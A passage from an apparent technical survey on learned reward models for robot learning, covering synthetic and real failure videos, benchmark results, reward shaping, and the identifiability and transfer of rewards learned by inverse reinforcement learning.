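Changing the instruction can at least make the bowl matter. If the instruction is "put the cup on the shelf and turn the bowl over" and the video shows the cup reaching the shelf while the bowl stays upright, the model has to look at the bowl to see what is missing. But the video still contains no toppled bowl, and under this instruction the mistake is leaving the bowl upright.

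### How RoboReward makes its negatives

RoboReward applies the second and third methods to a large number of robots. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 videos from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment and gave them the top grade of 5, since all were successful demonstrations. A language model corrected the spelling and grammar of the instructions. The researchers then generated new instructions in four stages:

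1. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans instructions that the same video would fulfil to different degrees, from grade 1 to grade 4.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3, writes one instruction for each grade.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the set. If the grades are inconsistent, the pipeline generates another.

They also cut each video at several fixed points and apply the same kind of check to the resulting grades. The whole process is too slow to run while a robot practises, so they use it to train a model that gives a grade in one step.

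The grading rules treat some requirements as minor. For example, if the right object is in the right place but a cloth that should have stayed under it is missing, the grade is 4. Similarly, toppling the bowl during a delivery might lower the grade by only one, unless the instruction makes the bowl central to the task.

Lee and colleagues added RoboArena's attempts, converting its human scores to the five grades. This gave them 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing, with no task description in more than one set. They used the training set to fine-tune the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL.

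In January 2026 they reported the mean absolute error of 22 models on the test set:

| Rank | Model | All subsets | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
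| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because it had planned and checked many of the test examples and people saw its reasoning when they confirmed the grades. On RoboArena, where people chose the grades, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B did before fine-tuning.

### The ablation and what it measures

To find out how much the synthetic negatives contribute, Lee and colleagues retrained the 4B model without some or all of them.

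| Training data | Error on all subsets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any synthetic negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Without synthetic negatives, the overall error rises by more than 70%. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, all from one robot platform, are too narrow for a general reward model. In the remaining training data, only RoboArena videos have low grades, so the model might rely on the kind of robot as a spurious feature and give videos of other robots a 5.

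However, the synthetic negatives made almost no difference on RoboArena, the only part of the test that contains real failures. Every low grade in the other 22 subsets comes from a changed instruction or a shortened video, because the original videos were all successes. The jump from 0.845 to 1.450 therefore shows mainly that a model needs edited negatives in training to score edited negatives at test time. It doesn't show that they help with real failures such as collisions or spills. They might still help with real failures on other robots, which the test set lacks.

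The experiment on a physical robot is stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward 8B to improve a pretrained policy on a WidowX arm, in two tasks and settings that were not in its training data. They ran 20 trials per condition.

| Reward during training | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
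| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement of success | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward recovers most of the benefit of human rewards on the drawer task and about two thirds on the monkey task. In both tasks the outcome is easy to see at the end, which suits a model that grades only the final state. RoboReward was trained on real failures from RoboArena as well as synthetic ones, so we can't tell from this result how much the synthetic failures helped.

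Gemini Robotics-ER made some basic errors. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks while the gripper still held the monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it identified the objects correctly but reported a grasp and a pull that the video did not show. They suspect that it infers the usual sequence of events from partial evidence.

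RoboReward 8B's accuracy is also uneven. Its error is 0.10 on a pick-and-place dataset from San Diego, but 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel. On Austin VIOLA, a set of household tasks, its error averages 1.20, compared with 0.28 for GPT-5. The towel and VIOLA subsets each had fewer than 170 training examples, but lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because two other subsets with equally few had errors below 0.5. A low average error is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will grade a particular robot.

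### Failures that people notice and reward models miss

Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with RoboArena's human judgements. They trained the first, ReWiND, on Open X-Embodiment with synthetic negatives. The second, GVL, uses a vision-language model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress in each frame. The third, Dopamine, is a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels.

The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking and placing. Agreement was in the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and 52–62% for using tools. In one video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some miss the plate, but the scores from ReWiND and GVL keep rising as the nuts spill.

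Harder tasks may also produce attempts that people would judge differently, but leaving the nuts beside the plate is clearly a failure. That attempt looks like progress and ends near the goal, a combination that reversing or shortening a successful video doesn't produce. Tian and colleagues similarly point out that ReWiND's edited videos lack the failures that arise when a policy reacts to the results of its own actions.

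They then tested whether examples of bad behaviour would help, by adding three kinds of information to GVL's prompt:

- **Written descriptions.** A language model summarised the evaluators' comments into typical mistakes, such as failing to release the object. This barely changed the rankings.
- **Descriptions with real failure videos.** Agreement improved by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, where mistakes are easy to see. It did not improve on the subtler tasks.
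- **Descriptions, videos and a reward for every moment.** Agreement improved by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

GVL, not a person, generated the moment-by-moment rewards. It scored each pair of rollouts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference. They then used the worse rollout's scores as the example. One human judgement per pair was enough to select a detailed label, but the label could be no better than the best of GVL's ten sets of scores.

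In one example, a robot drops a wiper during an attempt that otherwise looks normal. GVL lowered its score sharply at that moment only when its prompt included a dense negative example.

This supports the case for real failures, but the researchers tested only one model, changed its prompt without retraining it, and took the examples from the test tasks. *The Right Kind of Wrong* tried something similar with GVL and found almost no effect from any of four kinds of failure. That experiment used the older GPT-4o and gave one grade for each whole attempt, so the model or the labels might explain the difference.

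### Four objections to collecting bad data

Tian and colleagues discuss four reasons to doubt that robotics needs more recordings of failure.

One objection is that videos of undesired behaviour may add little, because vision-language models have already processed many accidents on the web. One reply is that such footage rarely shows robots and comes without human judgements of which robot behaviour to penalise. The low agreement on tool use fits this reply, but newer models have made the objection stronger. In the survey's benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol was better at ranking finished attempts than the specialised models RoboReward and Robometer, although it too missed most losses of progress.

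Others might blame the lack of force and touch sensors, but people judged the same rollouts without such readings.

Failures are too varied for any collection to cover them all, so it might be better to build models that estimate their own uncertainty. However, Tian and colleagues argue that calibrating such a model still requires examples of failure. A reward function can lower its score for images it is uncertain about without being calibrated, as PROGRESSOR does, but this also discourages good behaviour that is unfamiliar.

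The last alternative is to replace learned rewards with explicit rules. Tian and colleagues think such rules are hard to scale, but expect the two approaches to become complementary.

They also call for better ways of generating synthetic failures. They propose a loop in which real failures are used to improve a simulator, the simulator produces many variations, and the reward model trained on these variations is used on real robots, where new kinds of failure appear.

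### Causing accidents on purpose

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, object that shortened videos and changed instructions contain no collisions, missed grasps or drops. They make a simulated robot produce these events by interfering with a motion planner:

| Event | How they cause it |
|---|---|
| Collision | Turn off collision avoidance |
| Missed grasp | Move the grasp target so that the gripper closes on air |
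| Drop | Rotate the gripper at random while it carries the object |
| Clumsy movement | Add a little noise to the joints at every step |
| Recovery | Cause a collision, then plan a new path |

The simulator supplies the labels. In a failed attempt, the target value rises until the accident and then declines. In a recovery, it drops at the collision and then climbs again. Automatic checks remove attempts in which the interference did not work, such as when a shifted grasp still caught the object.

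The full dataset has about 27,000 episodes, including some from real robots. Training on failures as well as successes reduced the average error from 0.131 to 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, most of the test data came from simulators. On real videos the error was 0.259, about half that of the other models, none of which had learned from this dataset's labels.

Fang and colleagues also used the reward on a real robot arm. Adding it to the same training method raised the number of successes in ten trials from six to eight for stacking cups, and from four to seven for putting a ball in a basket. These differences are small enough to be partly luck.

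Another approach transfers a real failure to a new scene. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) takes the robot's motion from a recorded failure and the opening image from a successful attempt. It gives both to a *world model*, a network that generates video of what might happen next from an image and a sequence of movements. In one example, the recorded failure shows a reel falling outside a bin, and the generated video shows a different reel, in another arrangement of objects, falling onto the table.

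Santhosh and colleagues obtained 75 usable failure clips from 108 such combinations. Six showed a different failure from the intended one, so the team labelled each clip by what it showed. A failure detector trained on these clips and 66 real episodes found 33 of 36 failures in new recordings, compared with 28 for the best detector trained on real data alone. False alarms fell from five of 41 clean episodes to none. The experiment did not train a policy on the detector's output. The method also needs real failures to start from, so it can reproduce a known accident in more scenes but has limited ability to discover new ones.

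### Which failures are worth paying for?

*The Right Kind of Wrong* compares four sources of failures on the same five tabletop tasks. It uses the failures from each source to fine-tune a separate copy of Robometer, a reward model whose training data already included some failures.

| Source | Needs the robot? | Main difference from real use | Who labels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person guides the arm through a failure, and the robot repeats it | Yes, twice per example | The failures are staged | A person |
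| A policy attempts the task | Yes | None, but nobody controls which failures occur | A person |
| A person fails at the task by hand | No | A hand replaces the gripper | A person |
| Scripted failures in a simulated copy of the scene | For one successful demonstration | Appearance and physics | The simulator |

The researchers then used the rewards to improve a pretrained policy on three of the tasks, adding a human label for success at the end of each attempt. With the original Robometer as the reward, policies succeeded in 40% of trials on average. With the fine-tuned versions, the averages were between 60% and 73.3%. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best result, but the sources that took less effort came close.

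A cup-stacking task shows what can go wrong without suitable videos of failures. Some cups were already stacked at the start, so the original Robometer gave a score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. Training on that reward lowered the success rate from 45% to 5%.

More failures did not always help. With ten policy rollouts per task, the reward model ranked attempts as well as it did with five hand-guided ones, but with 20 it did worse than with no fine-tuning. Simulated failures helped up to ten per task and hurt at 25 or more. The larger sets also meant longer training, so the researchers can't say whether the extra failures or the extra training caused the decline. At five examples per task, plain untextured scenes worked as well as detailed reconstructions, but increasing to ten improved results further only with the detailed ones.

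The ranking of the four sources is uncertain, because each policy had only 20 trials per task. It is more certain that small numbers of these videos help, since all four sources beat the original reward on average. The other results depend on starting from Robometer, and a model with less prior training might need far more examples.

### Labels that record what went wrong

In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected failures on a much larger scale. They ran a pretrained policy on 85 tasks in two simulators and kept all 124,354 rollouts, of which 85,969 were failures. The failures resulted from the policy's own mistakes, as they would in practice, although the robots and objects were simulated.

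Labels for 29,500 of the rollouts record when each mistake happened, which of 36 types it was, what remained undone and whether the robot recovered. A vision-language model proposed these labels, and people checked a sample and corrected the ones that automatic checks had flagged. The model's labels agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The labels also revealed mistakes in 379 rollouts that the simulator counted as successes. If each rollout had only a success label, those mistakes would have counted as good behaviour.

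Their reward for each short sequence of actions is

r = (increase in predicted progress) + (predicted success, at the end) − (penalties for predicted mistakes).

A network detects whether a mistake has occurred, but the penalty is a separate term that people can read and change, like the penalty for tipping the bowl in the handwritten reward. However, someone has to list the types of mistake in advance.

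Zhao and colleagues compared several rewards on five simulated tasks, testing each policy on 100 fixed scenes per task.

| Reward during training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 38.0% |
| Success signal from the simulator | 40.8% |
| Learned progress and success | 40.0% |
| Learned progress and success, with penalties for mistakes | 50.6% |

The reward models behind the third and fourth rows learned from the same failures, and the third row's model estimated progress slightly more accurately (an error of 0.086 against 0.096). It still gave no advantage over the simulator's own success signal. Thousands of failures therefore improved the policy only when the labels described the mistakes and the reward penalised them. This agrees with the prompting experiment, in which videos of failure helped with tool use only when they came with a score for each moment.

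Results on the same dataset also show that training on failures from one simulator may not prepare a model for another. DenseReward had an error of 0.34 on these rollouts, about four times its error on its own test set and higher than RoboReward-4B's 0.25. Liang and colleagues warn in their survey that generated failures inherit the simulator's appearance, physics and list of possible accidents. Part of the gap may come from how Zhao and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common scale.

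### Breadth and fine judgement

Edited videos of successes and videos of real failures correct different errors in a learned reward. Editing takes little enough work to cover many robots and thousands of instructions, and ReWiND shows that it can improve rewards for rollouts from a real policy. But editing can only reorder or relabel footage of successes. To learn that a delivery is bad when the bowl falls, a model needs video of a falling bowl, whether from a real robot, a person or a good simulation.

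The evidence that these videos help across many datasets is stronger than the evidence that they help a model detect subtle mistakes. RoboReward's ablation covers many datasets, although most of its test failures are edited ones. The clearest gains on subtle mistakes come from a single prompted model and from five tasks in one simulator. RoboReward learned from both kinds of data, yet it missed nearly all the losses of progress in the survey's benchmark. Its labels describe only the final state, so it could not learn from them at what point something went wrong.

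When the number of rollouts is fixed, training a reward model on more tasks can also make it less accurate on some of them. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 4,739 rollouts and varied only the number of tasks. Going from 10 tasks to 50 reduced the average error across all 50 from 0.176 to 0.126, but raised it on the original 10 from 0.120 to 0.139. With five times as many rollouts, the model trained on all 50 tasks had lower error on both sets.

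## When can a learned reward transfer in principle?

Better videos and more detailed labels can make a reward more accurate in the settings people film. They may not help when the physics or the robot changes, because two rewards can rank all behaviour in the training environment the same way and still lead to opposite behaviour in another.

Suppose a robot moves a lever that sends a tray to position A or position B, and people want the tray at B. In every training video, moving the lever right sends the tray to B, and moving it left sends the tray to A. A reward for moving the lever right and a reward for having the tray at B both fit these videos. Then someone rewires the lever so that moving it right sends the tray to A.

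| Reward the robot optimises | Choice before rewiring | Choice after rewiring | Tray ends up at | Score for what people wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for moving the lever right | Right | Right | A | 0 |
| 1 for having the tray at B | Right | Left | B | 1 |

Undesired videos don't help here, because in them moving left and ending at A also always go together. A single clip in which the lever goes right but the tray jams before reaching B would separate the two rewards.

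### Shaping is harmless until the dynamics change

In tasks with many steps, a whole family of rewards explains the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described this family in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It comes from potential shaping, the bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) per step that the EPIC distance ignores. Over a long rollout, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

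Every term after the first state cancels, so all policies that start from s₀ get the same total bonus, and the best policy stays the best. If episodes end, Φ should be zero in the final state, because otherwise the agent could get a larger bonus by choosing where to stop.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual bonuses can still be positive all the way round a loop. With Φ = −1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, the bonus is 0.1 at every step, but the discounted total is 1 whatever the agent does. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling may alter the best policy unless we know more about the environment.

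Demonstrations from one environment can't reveal whether a learned reward contains such a bonus. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of the harm this can do. An agent starts in state S, goes to A or B, returns to S and repeats. The true reward is 1 for being in A and −1 for being in B. Adding a bonus with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1 and no discounting gives:

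| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| In S, take action a, which leads to A | 0 | 1 |
| In S, take action b, which leads to B | 0 | −1 |
| In A, return to S | 1 | 0 |
| In B, return to S | −1 | 0 |

A round trip through A gives a reward of 1 under both reward functions, and a round trip through B gives −1. If we swap the actions so that a leads to B, a shaped reward stored as a function of state and action still gives 1 for action a. The agent therefore keeps choosing a and gets a true reward of −1 on every trip.

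The bonus would have stayed harmless if the agent had recalculated it from the state it actually reached. Action a would then have earned Φ(B) − Φ(S) = −1, and the agent would have switched to b. But a function of s and a has the old outcome built into it. A reward computed from consecutive video frames has an advantage because its input includes the outcome.

Biza and colleagues' robots used a learned Φ in roughly this way, on top of a separate success signal. With that design, a poor Φ should mostly slow learning rather than give the robot a different goal, but the success signal still has to be correct in the new setting.

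### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Fu and colleagues wanted to learn a reward without the unwanted shaping. Generative adversarial imitation learning doesn't provide one, because once the agent matches the expert, its classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere. Their alternative, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), gives the classifier a particular structure:

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

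Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action. The method alternates between training D to distinguish expert steps from the agent's steps and improving the agent with the reward log D − log(1 − D). After training, the researchers keep g as the reward and discard h, which has the form of a shaping bonus.

When the agent matches the expert, f equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. Using f directly as the reward would therefore reward the agent for doing what the expert did in the training environment. A function of the current state alone can't represent preferences between actions, so if g depends only on the state, h has to represent them.

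Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. They also prove that a reward that works under all possible dynamics must depend on the state alone.

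The example with S, A and B fails the linking condition. S can lead to A or B, which links those two, but A and B lead only to S, so S isn't linked to either. Every round trip visits S once and either A or B once, so without discounting, the demonstrations would look the same whether the reward was one point in S or one point in each of A and B. The difference matters once an agent can stay in S. If the training environment had let the agent wait in any state, all three states would have been linked.

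This condition later turned out to be too weak. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases where the condition holds but AIRL still doesn't recover the reward, and replaces it with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also analyses transfer in terms of rank. Another method, *f-IRL* (2020), learns by matching how often the expert visits each state, but its transfer guarantee relies on the original linking condition.

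The state-only reward did transfer in experiments. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the researchers moved the opening in the wall to the other side after learning the reward. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led agents to the goal. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

In another experiment, the researchers learned a reward from a four-legged simulated robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl with the other two and scored 130, averaged over five runs. That was much better than the −59 scored by the imitation policy transferred directly from the intact robot, but less than half the 316 scored by training on the true reward.

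Leaving actions out of the reward also limits what it can represent. For example, a state-only reward can't include a penalty for effort. On the unmodified Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that included actions.

### What one environment leaves open

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers an observer who knows a demonstrator's policy exactly and has unlimited computing power. If the demonstrator follows either of two standard models, in which actions are partly random but better ones are more likely, every reward consistent with the behaviour ranks all policies in that environment correctly. If the observer knows only which actions are optimal, the consistent rewards share the best policies but may rank the others differently. The ambiguity in the reward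 is therefore mostly harmless if the environment stays the same.

Skalse and Abate then prove that even a tiny change in the dynamics removes the guarantee. Some reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour will be as far from the true reward in the new environment as their distance measure allows. The same is true of a change in the discount factor, except in environments where actions have no effect.

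Even a tiny change in the environment can matter, because a learned reward can assign any value to an outcome that never happened during training. Suppose cups never shatter in the training kitchen, and the learned reward happens to assign 10,000 to a shattered cup. If grasping a cup in a new kitchen shatters it once in a thousand attempts, that possibility adds 10 to the average reward for grasping.

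These are worst cases, and a particular learning method may never produce such a reward. Restricting which rewards are allowed can also restore some guarantees, as the state-only rule does in AIRL. But Skalse and Abate stress that this works only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. Letting rewards depend on the state and action but not the outcome is too weak a restriction, because the shaped reward in the S, A and B example has that form.

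### Demonstrations of one goal in several environments

After the lever is rewired, the demonstrator moves it left, so filming this as well rules out the reward for moving right. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) works out when this strategy is enough in general.

They assume that experts share one reward and get a small bonus for acting randomly, so that they take every action sometimes. For one expert, any reward of the form

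r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next state)

explains the policy π. The constant λ sets the size of the bonus for randomness, and v can be any function of the state. That leaves one free number per state. An expert in a second environment gives another formula for the same reward, with its own free numbers, and the two formulas have to agree for every state and action.

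In a grid with 100 states and four actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so observation cannot determine that constant. The rest of the reward is identifiable if and only if 199 of the equations are independent (in general, twice the number of states minus one). Rolland and colleagues found that two grids satisfied this condition when random movement made up 20% of the dynamics in one and 40% in the other. The condition also held for experts in the same grid with different discount factors.

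Demonstrations can't reveal the reward for some features, no matter how many experts provide them. For example, if a robot can't affect how bright a room is, a bonus for brightness never changes its behaviour, so demonstrations can't show whether the bonus exists. This ambiguity is harmless until the robot is moved to a room where it can control the lights.

A reward can sometimes transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing experts in two environments is enough for transfer to a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. They tested this in a grid with changing wind, which the agent can't control. The behaviour of experts in four environments with different wind patterns only partly determined the reward, but the learned reward still produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

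### When the formal condition holds and transfer still fails

Rolland and colleagues assume that the learner knows exactly how likely each expert is to take each action. In practice, the learner has a limited number of demonstrations and can find only a reward under which the experts are approximately optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the condition can then be misleading.

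In their example, the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The first expert's actions do not affect the next state, so a reward for being in state 0 would explain its behaviour equally well. In the second expert's environment, one action in one state changes the probabilities of the next state by a small amount β. Rolland and colleagues' condition holds for any β above zero.

Suppose the learner recovers the exact negative of the true reward. This explains the first expert's behaviour perfectly and the second's almost perfectly, because the second expert's actions have so little effect that almost any behaviour is close to optimal. But in a third environment, where actions matter more, an agent trained on the negated reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible score. For comparison, earning 1 at every step forever would be worth 10 at the example's discount factor.

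The condition fails to warn of this because it is either true or false, whereas what matters is how much the environments differ. For each environment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider all the changes to the reward that leave the expert's behaviour there unchanged. They then measure an angle θ between these sets of changes. Their bound on the transfer error is

(error in explaining the experts) / (C · sin²(θ/2)),

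where C depends on the task and on how random the experts are. Reducing the angle from 60° to 6° makes the bound about 90 times larger. C can also be tiny, so a useful guarantee may require an almost perfect explanation of the experts. In a windy grid, they learned rewards from one expert who faced a north wind and another who faced an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the rewards transferred better to a south wind.

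Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to environments similar enough to the original, if the reward has limited size and depends only on state and action, and a fixed amount of error is acceptable. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because they consider rewards that depend on the outcome of an action and measure errors relative to the size of the reward.

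### Choosing which environment to demonstrate in

If variety matters more than quantity, people collecting demonstrations should choose their environments carefully. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's mass, friction or starting position, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

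The method first collects demonstrations from each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first round, the upper bound on the error falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. If the task in an environment outside the collection depends on parts of the reward that no training environment reveals, some error may remain however many demonstrations people add.

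Villin and colleagues tested rewards learned from 100 demonstrations in 1,000 new, randomly generated environments. The table gives the worst loss compared with an optimal policy, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Training environments equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
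| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With only one training environment, learning a reward was worse than copying the expert's actions. The usual argument that rewards transfer better than behaviour therefore depends on varied demonstrations. When the environments were equally different, taking each in turn was nearly as good as choosing actively.

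In a test with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. The simulated expert moved at random in these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could reach. A person probably wouldn't respond to an impossible task in such an informative way.

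### Rewards that are high only near the demonstrations

A learned reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same but the agent starts somewhere new. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that has to reach the centre of a flat area. A useful reward would rise towards the centre from every direction. They trained a standard maximum-entropy method on four demonstrated paths, but the learned reward was high only close to those paths and gave the agent little guidance elsewhere.

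The training objective causes this by raising the reward of demonstrated paths relative to other paths. Narrow bands of high reward are enough to do that and to reproduce the demonstrations.

BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. The agent takes a few training steps on the current reward, and the algorithm compares its actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states. It then works backwards through those training steps to find how a small change in the reward would have brought the agent's actions closer to the expert's. Because the agent explores during training, the reward has to guide it in states the expert never visited. On two simulated robot tasks, BC-IRL's success rate was more than double that of earlier methods in difficult tests with new starting positions and goals. The method needs the expert's actions, so it can't learn from video alone.

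### What labelled videos can settle

A video classifier's log-odds reward compares how often a transition occurs in good and bad footage. These frequencies depend partly on what people wanted, but also on where the rollouts started and which movements the room allowed. Suppose a post stands to the right of the shelf in the training kitchen, and approaching from the left makes up 20% of the good footage and 4% of the bad. That approach earns log 5 = 1.61. If the post is on the left in the next kitchen, the classifier may still give a reward of 1.61 for steering the arm towards it. The state-action rewards in the maze experiment failed in the same way. Unlike AIRL, a plain classifier has no separate term that can absorb such shaping.

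Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that maximum-likelihood methods also tend to give more reward to whatever imperfect demonstrators do often, even when it isn't optimal. Their method instead keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set, but a constant reward always remains in it.

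Labelled undesired videos rule out a constant reward, as ranked pairs do, but they can't distinguish between two rewards that give the same scores to every frame of every training video. The classification and comparison losses depend only on those scores, so they are equal for both rewards. Which of the two the network learns depends on its architecture, pretraining and the details of optimisation.

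In principle, judgements of many different rollouts can reveal more than demonstrations of the best behaviour. If people could give the exact total reward of every rollout possible in the training environment, this would determine the reward except for potential shaping and the values of impossible transitions, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Shaping calculated from actual outcomes is harmless under new dynamics as long as the discount factor stays the same, so the remaining risk would come from transitions that were impossible in training. A few dozen clips with one label each provide far less information than this.

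The guarantees for demonstrations don't cover a video classifier either, because all of them assume more information than video provides:

| Result | What the learner knows about actions | Assumed demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| A state-only reward transfers (Fu and colleagues) | Recorded actions | Optimal, with some randomness |
| Several environments identify the reward (Rolland and colleagues) | The exact probability of every action | Optimal, with some randomness |
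| The angle limits the transfer error (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | Recorded actions | The same, though an extension allows imperfect experts at the cost of more error |
| Error falls with chosen environments (Villin and colleagues) | Recorded actions | The same, with a similar extension |
| No guarantee after a change in dynamics (Skalse and Abate) | The exact policy | Optimal, or one of two partly random models |

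The negative result in the last row applies to videos of demonstrations as well, since they contain less information than the exact policy.

A reward that takes only images as input can still depend on the robot's actions, because the images usually show the robot moving. It therefore isn't necessarily the state-only reward that AIRL needs. For example, a network that receives no action data can reward the sight of a lever moving right. To prevent this, the training videos would have to include cases in which the usual movement doesn't produce the usual result, and others in which a different movement does. For the cup and the shelf, these could be a normal reach that leaves the cup behind and a successful delivery from an unusual direction.

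## Does the reward carry over to new scenes, tasks and robots?

No theorem establishes whether a reward learned from labelled video will transfer, so researchers have to test this by experiment. Zhang and colleagues group the tests by whether they change the task, the viewpoint or scene, or the body, although one experiment often changes several of these at once. Interpreting a result also requires knowing what stayed the same, because a robot that fails in a new kitchen may have a good reward but a bad policy, and one that succeeds may have practised there for hours.

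### Human videos in place of more robot videos

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, tested DVD, a model that takes two videos and outputs the probability R that both show the same task. For videos A and A′ of one task and B of another, training maximises

log R(A, A′) + log(1 − R(A, B)).

To use DVD as a reward, a person supplies a clip of someone doing the task, and R scores how well the robot's video matches it. In training, the pairs meant to score low always show two different tasks, so DVD doesn't learn to tell good attempts at a task from bad ones. Some of its tasks look like failures, such as poking an object too lightly to move it, but the model treats them as separate tasks.

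The main experiments used a simulated robot arm at a table with a drawer, a tap, a cup and a coffee machine. Chen and colleagues recorded 120 robot videos for each of three tasks, half of them in a rearranged version of the training scene. They added between 853 and 3,170 clips per task from Something-Something, a public collection of videos of people performing simple actions with everyday objects.

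The robot used this reward to plan, not to train a policy. For each plan, it sampled 100 sequences of actions, and a video-prediction model generated what the camera would show for each. DVD scored the generated videos, and the robot carried out one of the five highest-scoring sequences. The researchers trained a separate prediction model in each test scene, on 10,000 episodes of random movement. This tests the reward cleanly, because the robot already has a model of how the new scene behaves. But it also means that the robot needed data from each new scene before it could work there. And choosing among 100 random sequences exploits errors in the reward much less than a long run of reinforcement learning would.

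The three test scenes were progressively harder:

1. Different colours.
2. Different colours and a different camera viewpoint.
3. Different colours, viewpoint and arrangement of objects.

Adding human videos to the robot videos raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average. Even human videos of unrelated tasks helped. Robot videos mattered too. Concept2Robot, an earlier classifier that learned only from the human clips, did about 20 points worse than DVD. However, 20 robot videos per task worked almost as well as 120.

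Choosing between the two models by their accuracy on held-out videos would have favoured the one whose reward transferred worse. The robot-only model classified 99% of its validation pairs correctly, compared with 89% for the model with twelve human tasks. The second model had a harder validation set because it also had to classify human videos.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the target tasks from DVD's training videos and stayed in the original scene. The robot videos now showed it opening the drawer, moving an object from right to left, and leaving everything alone. The table gives success rates on three new tasks:

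| Training videos | Close the drawer | Turn the tap right | Push the cup away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20% | 9% | 32% | 20% |
| Robot only | 67% | 1% | 30% | 33% |
| Robot and 3 human tasks | 66% | 19% | 40% | 42% |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 59% | 17% | 56% | 44% |
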